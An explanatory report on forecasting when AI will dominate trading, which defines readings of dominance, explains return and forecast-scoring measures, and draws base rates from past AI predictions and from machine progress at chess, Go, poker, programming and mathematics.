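# Forecasting when AI will dominate trading and other narrow competitive domains

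## What the forecast claims and the terms needed to judge it

Trading is the buying and selling of financial assets, such as shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, for profit. It is also a contest, because traders compete for the same mispriced assets and measure their success in money. For decades people have predicted that machines would beat the best humans at contests with rules and a score, first at chess, then at Go and poker, and more recently at forecasting tournaments and sports betting. Trading has more money at stake than any of these.

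Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about the economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI), gave a short version of the forecast in a social media post in March 2026. He wrote that the easiest way to make money fast from a superhuman AI would be "in the financial markets, almost by definition". The first laboratory to build one would therefore keep it secret for as long as it could, he argued, because trading "beats charging for API access", meaning charging other companies to use its models. gentic.news' *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (2026) reproduces the post. Much of the argument depends on the words "almost by definition". If "superhuman" means better than people at everything that makes money, a superhuman AI would by definition trade better than people. The open question is then when such a system will exist, and Mollick gave no date.

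Other versions of the forecast concern nearer or narrower events. *The last market maker?*, a January 2026 article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, describes a future in which very fast general AI systems set prices across many exchanges at once, until human day traders lose their advantage. The headline of a June 2025 MarketWatch story, reprinted by iTiger as *A professor testing ChatGPT's, DeepSeek's and Grok's stock-picking skills*, suggested that stockbrokers should already worry. The finance professor in the story, Alejandro Lopez-Lira, had chatbots choose portfolios of shares and funds, but a person still had to give them the information they needed.

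Some doubters are enthusiastic about AI in general. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates was an early investor in OpenAI, yet considered picking stocks with AI "a hopeless path", Fortune (2023) reported. Jensen was judging models far weaker than today's. Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine treated the idea mostly as a joke in a column quoted in Observational Epidemiology's *A Blacker Black Box* (2025). Levine compared two ways of predicting share prices with AI. A firm can train a model on large amounts of market data, roughly as the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies does, or anyone can ask a chatbot for a report on Nvidia in the style of Warren Buffett. Levine noted that the public can use the chatbot but can't subscribe to Renaissance's model for $20 a month.

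Levine and Mollick, starting from opposite directions, both conclude that the owner of a model that reliably made money in markets would have little reason to rent it out cheaply. A chatbot on general sale therefore probably cannot reliably make money in markets without much help. This inference is uncertain because a laboratory may never have tried trading with its model, or may lack the data and trading systems that a hedge fund has.

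### Four readings of "dominate"

"AI will dominate trading" has at least four readings, and some of them came true long ago.

In the weakest sense of the term, AI dominates trading if computers carry out most trades. This has long been true in the large stock and futures markets, so a forecast that uses this definition predicts something that has already happened. When a pension fund decides to buy a million shares, for example, a program typically cuts the order into small pieces and sends them out over the day. The program is executing a decision made by a person or committee.

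A stronger reading is that AI reaches parity with a typical professional, meaning that its performance is statistically indistinguishable from that of a named human group. This is a low standard in fund management. Most actively managed funds trail the broad market, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) notes in a reprinted Bloomberg report, so an index fund, which just holds the shares in a market index, already outperforms the typical manager without forecasting anything. Chatbots that trade by themselves have not yet shown parity. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 public trading contests for AI models, and the median model made a profit in only two. The Bloomberg report likens this to the human record, but that comparison is too favorable to the models, because a fund can trail a market that rises 18% and still earn its clients 15%, while the median model in most of these contests earned nothing or lost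 money.

Another claim is that AI outperforms the best professionals. This report calls that "dominance", meaning sustained performance above the best human competitors, under stated rules and at a scale that matters in the domain. For most kinds of trading, dominance is still a forecast, and the human competitor is harder to define than in chess. Garry Kasparov played IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, alone, but the best traders work inside firms full of software. A forecaster therefore has to say whether AI must beat a person with a spreadsheet or Renaissance with all its researchers and models, which is much harder.

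The most ambitious reading is that AI-run capital, meaning money that machines invest without a person approving each decision, takes most of the available profit. Mollick's post comes closest to this reading, because the winnings would have to exceed what a laboratory earns from selling access to its models, but it too is a forecast. This reading could prove wrong even if AI becomes the most skilled trader. Felix describes a future in which the gaps between buying and selling prices narrow and easy profits disappear, which would leave machines as the best traders in a market with less profit for anyone to take.

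The claim that AI makes a trading firm cheaper to run is often confused with these claims. Wallstreetcn's *关掉“古法研究型”后，他用AI Agent做了一家“AI时代对冲基金”*, a Chinese-language profile from September 2026, describes Bracket22, where Brian Kelly trades his own money with the help of four AI agents but still makes the final decisions. Kelly puts the agents' yearly cost at $30,000 to $40,000, compared with about $5 million for the staff and offices of an earlier fund, and estimates that his own productivity has risen at least tenfold. He has published no investment return. The savings may well be real, but they don't show that the agents pick better trades than the old staff did.

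The answer also depends on the kind of trading:

- A market maker offers to buy and to sell the same asset all day, for example at $10.00 and $10.01, and earns the gap.
- A high-frequency trader uses very fast computers to act on small price differences within thousandths of a second or less.
- A stock picker buys shares in companies that look likely to do better than others over months or years.
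- A macro trader bets on whole economies through interest rates, currencies and commodities.

People have long been unable to react fast enough to compete with machines in high-frequency trading. Most recent public tests of chatbots concern stock picking.

### Specialised systems and LLM agents

The word "AI" covers two kinds of system with very different records in markets. A specialised machine-learning system is a statistical model that a firm trains on financial data for one job, such as predicting a share's price an hour ahead. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from large amounts of text and can attempt almost any task described in words. An LLM agent is an LLM that uses tools and takes a series of actions by itself, such as placing trades.

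Specialised AI systems have been used in trading for years. Renaissance has reportedly had some success with machine learning, and two of its recent chief executives, Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, had been AI researchers, according to a 2023 Noahpinion post. The post also cited a Wall Street Journal warning that market data are scarcer and noisier than the text used to train chatbots.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, describes the gap between LLM trading bots and professional funds in Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, from spring 2026. The closest professional equivalent to what the bots attempt is statistical arbitrage, which means predicting price movements over minutes, hours or days. Funds that do it well have separate processes for finding signals, combining positions into a portfolio and estimating what each trade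 will cost, and a person can spend a career on any one of them. Some of the public bots did little more than ask ChatGPT what to buy today. Izydorczyk calls the bots' results so far "indistinguishable from random". He does not think the gap is permanent, because agents might eventually replicate the whole process and newcomers sometimes move first by ignoring problems that hold specialists back.

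People use evidence about specialised systems to judge general AI, and the reverse. Felix extrapolates from Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo to general AI in finance, although both were specialised systems that did not trade shares. The opposite mistake is to judge specialised trading systems by a contest between LLMs, such as Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. According to ThinkAdvisor, eight LLMs traded US technology shares there in four two-week competitions, with $10,000 each per competition, and together lost about a third of the money. That poor result has no bearing on whether Renaissance's models work, and it is limited evidence about how LLMs would perform in better conditions. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper execution.

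Many firms combine the two. A 2026 paper summarised in Harbourfront Quant's *How Effective Are LLM Trading Agents?* recommends that LLMs extract information from news and company filings, while separate quantitative models make the forecasts and other modules set the size of each trade. Large funds similarly limit the LLM's role. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports that an LLM system at Man Group drafts the rationale for trades, and that a portfolio manager at Bridgewater must sign off any trade the system suggests. Both firms can truthfully claim to trade with AI, but one would need to know which part of the process chose the trades before counting their profits as evidence for dominance.

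The economist Brunnermeier (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* that handing decisions to an AI agent differs in kind from more sophisticated algorithmic trading, because people may lack the concepts to understand how the agent decides. If so, the long record of trading algorithms is a weak guide to what agents will do.

### How to score a trader

Suppose a fund starts the year with $100 million and ends it with $120 million, and no client has added or withdrawn money. Its return is 20%. The fund is compared with a benchmark, usually an index of the market it invests in. If the benchmark rose 18%, a client could have earned 18 of the 20 points from an index fund, which leaves 2 points to explain.

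Some of the 2 points may be payment for risk. Factor exposure is the part of a return that comes from holding the whole market or a common style, such as large or fast-rising shares. Say that the fund's holdings tend to move 1.1% when the market moves 1%, and that government bills, the usual stand-in for a risk-free investment, paid 4%. The market then paid 14 points more than the bills, and the fund's market exposure should have earned it 1.1 times as much. Alpha is the return left after removing factor exposures:

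alpha = 20 − [4 + 1.1 × (18 − 4)] = 0.6 percentage points

If the fund also favoured large companies, and that added 1 point to its return that year, alpha falls from 0.6 to −0.4. The manager beat the market, but their choice of shares left the fund with slightly less than its exposures alone would have returned. Even if alpha had stayed at 0.6, one year would be too short to rule out luck.

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, a measure of how widely they swing. Yearly returns of 9%, 10% and 11% have a volatility of 1 percentage point, while returns of −20%, 10% and 40% have the same average but a volatility of 30 points. The Sharpe ratio is the return above the risk-free rate divided by volatility, using annual figures unless stated otherwise. With a volatility of 20%, the fund in the example has a Sharpe ratio of (20 − 4) / 20 = 0.8. If the market's volatility was 16%, its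 ratio was (18 − 4) / 16, or about 0.88, so the market earned more above the risk-free rate per unit of volatility.

The same arithmetic can undo much larger gains. *AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) reports a test in which a Tsinghua University team had ten AI models run simulated portfolios of Chinese shares from the start of 2024 to 10 April 2026. Five of the models beat the benchmark index, which returned 36.9%, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus returned 85.3%. After the researchers removed factor and style exposures, every model, including Qwen, had negative alpha except Claude Opus 4.7, whose alpha was 0.2% over the whole period.

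The Tsinghua test was a backtest, a test of a trading method on past market data. Someone might apply the rule "buy any share that fell 5% yesterday and sell it a week later" to ten years of prices and find a gain of 12% a year, though no one actually earned it. The typical danger in a backtest is leakage, which occurs when information from after the decision date reaches the system, for example through its training data. An LLM asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on accounts of the crash. The Tsinghua team tried to prevent this by removing details that identified the shares. Leakage is harder to rule out for an LLM than for a specialised model because, as Observational Epidemiology points out, no outsider can know everything in a training set scraped from the internet.

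Forecasting contests score people on the probabilities they give instead of the money they make. The Brier score is the average squared difference between those probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

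Edge is the amount by which a trader's or bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than those implied by the market price. A trader needs an edge to make money, so a good Brier score is not enough. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and costs 60 cents, which implies a probability of about 60%. If the true chance is 65% and the trader estimates 64%, the trader is off by 1 point and the market by 5, so the edge is 4 points. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich*, from May 2026, argues that a chatbot has no edge because it reproduces the average investor, who has none. This is a fair objection to a model that only imitates text, but it has less force against a system trained on results. The game program AlphaZero, for example, learned chess from its own wins and losses, without human openings.

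A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened among comparable past cases, and the reference class is the set of cases one chooses to count. In Alpha Arena, models finished in profit in 6 of 32 results, a base rate of 19%. By Flat Circle's count, at least one model made money in 11 out of 11 contests. Both figures are correct, but the first counts individual results and the second counts contests. New evidence changes the estimated probability of the forecast by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. If the forecast starts with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, a result with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the odds to 2 to 4, a chance of 33%.

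Assessing the forecast starts with specifying how to read it, and which kind of AI system and trading it covers. Base rates can then be drawn from the record of past predictions about AI and from how quickly machines overtook people in earlier contests. The next step is to extend the trend in AI forecasting skill to estimate a date for parity with humans, and to ask whether a more skilful trader would earn more. The assessment then considers what backtests can establish, how long a trading record has to be, how AI models have performed in live markets, and how well they do at prediction, bet sizing and adaptation separately. The results of machine-run funds and trading firms provide a professional benchmark. The last step is to set measurable milestones in advance that would raise or lower confidence in the forecast, and to update that confidence as they are met or missed.

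## How often past predictions about AI came true

A few hundred predictions about AI have now reached their target dates. Their record gives forecasters a starting estimate for trading before they consider anything specific to markets. The base rate is the share that came true among predictions that people wrote down before the outcome, with a date and a result that someone can check. The initial list should include every prediction a forecaster made, because a list assembled later from memory will contain too many famous successes and blunders.

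The hit rate also depends on how bold the predictions were. Anyone can score close to 100% by predicting each year that nothing unusual will happen. Brier scores partly solve this problem when forecasters state probabilities, because a forecaster who gives an unlikely event a 10% chance is penalized only slightly when it doesn't happen.

### The scored records

Since 2018, each edition of the State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, has ended with about ten predictions for the following twelve months. The report's team grades them a year later. Through the 2026 edition, the team had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial counts as half a hit. The latest batch, from the 2025 edition, had 2 hits, 5 partials and 3 misses. Its hit rate is 20% if partials count as misses, 45% if they count as half hits,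 and 70% if they count as hits.

The State of AI Report team grades its own predictions, sometimes generously. In 2021 it predicted that small image-recognition models would match the record accuracy with a tenth of the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scorecard in *AI predictions for 2027* counts this as a hit, though the model reached 89.53% against a record of 90.88% and was about a fifth of the size. Some predictions marked as misses came true later. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to export controls.

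In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good school essay and winning the World Series of Poker. For each milestone, they estimated the number of years until the chance of AI reaching it would be 10%, 50% and 90%. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI was publicly known to do by February 2023. The answers implied that about 9 milestones would be reached by then. Levermore judged that 10 had been, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

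*Scoring forecasts* originally gave the experts a Brier score of 0.19, then revised it to 0.21 after readers persuaded Levermore to change two of his grades. That beats the 0.25 from always answering 50% and the 0.36 from picking at random among 10%, 50% and 90%. Levermore also tested whether the experts expected progress too early or too late by stretching and shrinking their timelines. Their score would have worsened to 0.26 if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Overall, they were neither too hopeful nor too cautious, but AI advanced faster than they expected in text and code and more slowly in games and robotics.

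Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the forecasts were much worse. About a year later, Alexander graded them in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, and found that nine milestones had come earlier than forecast and none later. The experts had expected AI to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had already beaten top players in 2019. ChatGPT appeared three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the experts had expected to take between four and ten years.

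The score of nine to nothing exaggerates the error, because no median date in the 2022 answers fell before 2024 and so no milestone could have been late by 2023. The experts were still wrong to give future dates for things that had already happened. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, perhaps five to ten for a task of medium difficulty, no matter when they are asked. The typical predicted date moved three years later between the two surveys, which were six years apart. If he is right, the 2016 experts were partly lucky that AI achieved the medium tasks on schedule. They did know something about which tasks AI would achieve first, because the Brier score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The 2022 experts knew little about the order. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they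 expected and the actual order.

Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well as the 2016 experts. In Metaculus's own analysis of 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, the median user forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better, and a version weighted toward users with good records scored 0.182. Critics had calculated a score of 0.237 from fewer of the site's questions and called it close to chance. Scores from samples this small can vary considerably by luck. When Metaculus staff simulated the 64 questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasts, whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time, scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of runs.

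Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, commissioned a separate tournament on Metaculus and checked the direction of the errors once 69 of its 111 questions had resolved. It found no overall bias, but the forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

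The largest underestimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* They debated in teams for four months, with rewards for accuracy and for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

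| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about new technology. Across all 38 resolved questions, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that forecasters in earlier contests also underestimated AI progress, on MATH and MMLU, first in a contest that the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in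 2021 and again in his follow-up for 2023.

A more recent forecast may also turn out too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model reached 3.1 hours on this measure before the survey closed.

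Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the online forum LessWrong, gives the opposite impression. Taylor graded twelve public predictions about 2025, most of which had overestimated AI. One was correct, one was partly correct and ten were false or mostly false. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025, and another poster had expected a new AI agent to replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. The correct prediction came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who had said that no system would solve more than four of the hard tasks on a list. One of the ten failed predictions, Taylor's own, had underestimated AI.

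### Why the records disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what the questions measure. A laboratory can work directly on a benchmark and publish its new score the same day. Whether AI replaces half of all office workers also depends on employers, customers and regulators, who move more slowly. Open Philanthropy's result is good evidence for this, because the same forecasters, in one tournament, guessed too low on benchmarks and too high on most other measures. The State of AI Report's record also fits. Counting partly correct predictions as half, the team scored 63% on research predictions up to the 2024 edition and 38% on both investment and geopolitics, with only four predictions in each of the last two groups.

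The economic effects of AI do not always lag behind its test scores. A survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025 was nearly right on benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Of five median forecasts, two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. But the median forecast for the combined annualized revenue (the latest rate of sales scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author took the survey, reports that the author's own forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

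The record also depends on who makes predictions. People who expect little to change seldom announce it, and Taylor notes that those who make notable near-term predictions tend to expect impressive AI. The organisers of the 2022 tournament instead recruited participants and gave them fixed questions, so doubters' answers counted as much as anyone's. Enthusiasm does not always make short-term forecasts less accurate. Half of Epoch AI's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and over one year their forecasts were about as accurate as those of respondents who expected this later. Relying on other people's enthusiasm may do more harm to accuracy. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, graded his own predictions and got a Brier score of 0.22. He did best where he extended a measured trend, and worse where he relied on a few bullish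 experts or a vague sense that a field was hot.

The wording of a prediction can also create an apparent bias. "AI will do X by the end of 2025" fails only if X comes late or never. If X happens in January, the prediction counts as a success and the forecaster's excess caution goes unrecorded. A collection of such claims will therefore show mostly errors of optimism, even if the forecasters had no bias. Grading predictions by the speed of progress avoids this and also shows how close a missed prediction came. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with AI 2027, the group's own scenario of very rapid progress, and estimates that the measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

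All these records contain fewer independent cases than their totals suggest. ChatGPT alone settled five of the milestones in the 2022 survey. Participants in the 2022 tournament stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out, and their four big errors on AI all concern the rapid improvement in language models that followed. These nine cases are closer to one demonstration that experts underestimate AI than to nine separate ones.

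### Narrowing the reference class

Suppose someone forecasts that AI will beat the best human stock pickers in a named competition by the end of 2028. The closer reference class is past predictions that AI would beat top humans at a named contest by a named date. The State of AI Report's 48% success rate is less relevant, because its 69 predictions include company takeovers, court rulings and a hit song.

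Three of the 69 predictions come close to forecasting that AI would dominate a narrow competitive domain, but only the one about StarCraft is a clear case. The 2018 edition predicted that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind would make a breakthrough at this strategy game, and the team counted the prediction as correct after DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a leading professional 5–0. The 2021 edition predicted that AI agents would surpass people in "large and rich game environments", without naming a game. The team counted this as correct too, because two research projects had "made progress in this direction". The third prediction, from 2023, was about beating earlier AI systems rather than people, and it did not come true.

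Seven milestones in the 2016 survey were contests against top humans. For three of them (poker, StarCraft and the video game Angry Birds), the date by which experts gave AI a 50% chance of success had passed when Levermore scored the predictions. The dates for Go with limited practice, a set of Atari games and a 5 km race fell in 2025 and 2026, too late for his scoring, and the date for the Putnam mathematics competition was 2051. Brundage gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018.

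Whether a forecast about StarCraft counts as correct can depend on when it is graded and how strictly. AlphaStar won ten games against two professionals in December 2018, but DeepMind did not reveal the results until 24 January 2019 (Newcomb 2019, *Have Hope, Humanity*). Anyone who graded Brundage's forecast on New Year's Day would have marked it wrong. One of the two players, known as MaNa, seems to have ranked 13th in the 2018 championship standings, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. A later version of AlphaStar reached the game's Grandmaster level under stricter limits on its speed, but still lost some games to professionals (Irpan 2019, *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*). Levermore first counted the survey's StarCraft milestone as reached, then changed his mind because he decided that "best human players" had to mean the very best.

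The table grades all five forecasts by both standards.

| Forecast | Due | AI beat strong professionals | AI beat the very best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker, 2016 survey | 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Angry Birds, 2016 survey | 2020 | No | No |
| StarCraft, 2016 survey | 2021 | Yes | No |
| StarCraft, Brundage | End of 2018 | Yes | No |
| StarCraft, State of AI Report | 2019 | Yes | No |

Four of the five forecasts came true by the easier standard, and one did by the harder standard. Three of the five are about StarCraft and depend on the same program, so it is fairer to count contests, which gives two of three or one of three. The count leaves out the Mathematical Olympiad because few participants in the 2022 tournament expected AI to win a gold medal as early as 2025, so most of their forecast dates had not yet passed. Forecasts that are not yet due can count only as early successes, so including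 them would raise the rate.

Wilson's formula, a standard method for putting a margin of error on a proportion, shows what the narrower class costs:

| Reference class | Hits | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All State of AI predictions | 33 of 69 | 48% | 36% to 59% |
| Contests, strong professionals | 2 of 3 | 67% | 21% to 94% |
| Contests, the very best | 1 of 3 | 33% | 6% to 79% |

The estimate moves by 15 to 19 points, and the interval becomes more than three times as wide. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the cases were independent and the grades certain. Three contests are too few to tell whether such forecasts do better or worse than AI predictions in general.

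A reasonable compromise is to count the broad class, with its 48% hit rate, as ten cases, which gives 4.8 hits. Adding the three contests brings the total to 5.8 hits in 13 (45%) by the harder standard, or 6.8 in 13 (52%) by the easier one. The choice of ten is a judgement, and someone who thinks takeovers and hit songs are weak evidence about contests should use a smaller number. The experts' own probabilities slightly favour the lower figure. The chances they gave of success by the scoring date, rounded down as Levermore rounded them, add up to 2.3 across all seven contests in the 2016 survey, and AI had succeeded only at poker.

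Dominating trading means beating the best traders, so the 45% is the better starting estimate. It applies only to dates that a careful forecaster considers about as likely as not to be met. The survey's dates and Brundage's were of this kind, and a well-calibrated forecaster would be right about half the time on such dates. A claim with an earlier date should start with a lower probability.

Trading also differs from the games in how hard people try and how much they disclose. Levermore thinks Angry Birds remained unbeaten mostly because no laboratory seriously tried to beat it, whereas people have tried hard to beat the stock market. But he counted only achievements that laboratories had made public. If Mollick is right that the owner of an AI that dominated trading would keep it secret, the forecast could still be counted as failed years after it had come true.

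Taylor's collection is a closer match than the survey for a bold claim on social media that AI will out-trade every hedge fund by next year. Apart from Marcus's prediction and Taylor's own, it contains ten forecasts of rapid change, none of which fully came true. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure so that a short record never produces an estimate of zero. This turns 0 in 10 into 1 in 12, or about 8%.

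## How fast machines overtook people in earlier contests

A second base rate is how long machines took to go from amateur level to beating the champion in earlier contests. In chess and Go, this took decades. In two-player poker, a program from Carnegie Mellon University finished behind four top professionals in 2015, and its successor beat a similar team 20 months later. If trading turns out to be like poker, the weak results of today's chatbots are poor evidence of how AI will trade in 2028.

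### Chess and Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years "a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the text. Simon (1998), in *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, an email to another professor, says that 1958, the year many accounts give, is the date of publication. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a chess player who had read about the program behind the prediction and laughed, "because I knew too much about chess". Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in May 1997, 40 years after the prediction.

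Elo ratings estimate a chess player's strength from game results, and run from about 800 for a beginner to a human record of 2882. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to climb from beginner to superhuman level. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the best program on a 1984 home computer had a rating of 1631, roughly that of a club player, and by 2005 a program on an ordinary PC had passed the best humans. That is an average gain of about 60 points a year over 21 years.

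Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, reaching it in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Experts underestimated the programs. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might need another ten years to beat a top professional without a head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in two, beating Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee had expected to win at least four of the five games. Coulom's guess was probably fair for the older methods, but AlphaGo used neural networks that had learned from human games and then from games against itself.

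In both chess and Go, the final step to beating a top human player took little time. Deep Blue lost its first match to Kasparov in February 1996 and won the rematch 15 months later. AlphaGo beat the European champion five months before it beat Lee Sedol.

### Poker, from Claudico to Pluribus

In Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, each player has two hidden cards and shares up to five visible cards with the other players. There are four rounds of betting, and in the no-limit version a player may bet any amount up to all of their chips. A good player has to bluff, but not so often that opponents come to expect it.

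In April 2015, four of the world's ten best players of two-player poker played Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico. *Poker Pros Lead at Halfway Point of "Brains Vs. Artificial Intelligence"* (Walters and Watts, 2015) reported that they were confident they would crush it. After 80,000 hands they were ahead by a combined 732,713 chips, although one of them, Jason Les, had lost to the program. Another, Doug Polk, thought Claudico was good but not top-notch, and was puzzled that it would bet $19,000 to win a $700 pot. The university called the match a statistical tie. *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015) said that, at its recent rate of improvement, the program might be clearly better than the professionals after only another year.

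In January 2017, 20 months after the first match, the program's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, including Les and Dong Kim, who had both played in that match. Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead and beat each of them individually. The professionals studied its play together throughout the event. Each night a program found and repaired the three most important weaknesses they had exploited, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

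Pluribus extended the result to six players in 2019. As Brown and Sandholm describe in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, it began by playing at random against copies of itself. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse each other available action would have done, and added the difference to that action's running total, called regret. It then chose actions with high regret more often. Eight days of this training on one server, which would have cost about $144 to rent, produced a strategy for the whole game. During play, Pluribus refined the strategy by searching ahead from its current position.

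Pluribus played 10,000 hands of poker against 13 professionals who had each won more than $1 million, with five of them at the table at a time. That was far too few hands for an ordinary chip count to mean much, so Brown and Sandholm used AIVAT, a method that reduces the effect of luck on the score.

Suppose the AI and one opponent have each put $500 into the pot, the betting is over, and the AI has an 80% chance of winning with one card to come. On average it will gain 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $500 = $300. If the AI loses $500, AIVAT adds $800 to the result, and if it wins $500, AIVAT subtracts $200, so the hand counts as a $300 gain either way. AIVAT also uses the fact that opponents who cannot see the AI's cards would have acted the same whatever it held, as *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) explains.

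These corrections average out to zero, so they favour neither side. *AIVAT* (2016) found that they cut the standard deviation of results to about a third, so a tenth of the hands gives the same statistical confidence. Without AIVAT, the 12-day Pluribus experiment would have taken about four months. More recent versions need even fewer hands. *PokerSkill* (2026), which tests language models at poker, treats 5,000 corrected hands as equivalent to about 150,000 raw ones.

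The three matches can be compared in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is a forced bet, which was $100 in the Claudico match, according to The Robot Report. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the average result.

| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 | Pluribus, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players at the table | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
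| Ahead at the end | Humans | AI | AI |
| Margin, in thousandths of a big blind per hand | 92 | 147 | 48 |
| Margin divided by standard error | About 1.8 | About 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Score corrected with AIVAT | No | No | Yes |

Libratus's lead of 3.5 standard errors follows from the p-value of 0.0002 that Brown and Sandholm (2017) reported. The humans' lead of 1.8 over Claudico is an estimate, which assumes that luck affected each hand as much as it did in the Libratus match. If the estimate is about right, the humans' lead in 2015 was nearly as convincing as Pluribus's lead in 2019, yet the university called the 2015 match a tie and the researchers called Pluribus superhuman. Pluribus's lead fell short of the 1.96 standard errors that the usual two-sided test requires, but it passed the one-sided test that Brown and Sandholm used, which requires about 1.64.

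In a second experiment, over another 10,000 hands, two other professionals each played against five copies of Pluribus and lost by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, or 2.1 standard errors. The two experiments combined put Pluribus ahead by about 2.9 standard errors, which is good evidence that it was better than the people it played, though Libratus still has the clearest win of the three.

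### Programming and mathematics

Competitive programmers write code to solve problems within a time limit, and a computer checks their answers. In February 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the middle-ranked entrant in online contests. About three and a half years later, in September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university competition, where the best human team solved 11.

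FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI released in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, often after weeks of work, and a computer can check each answer. The best score at launch was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (*AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, 2026).

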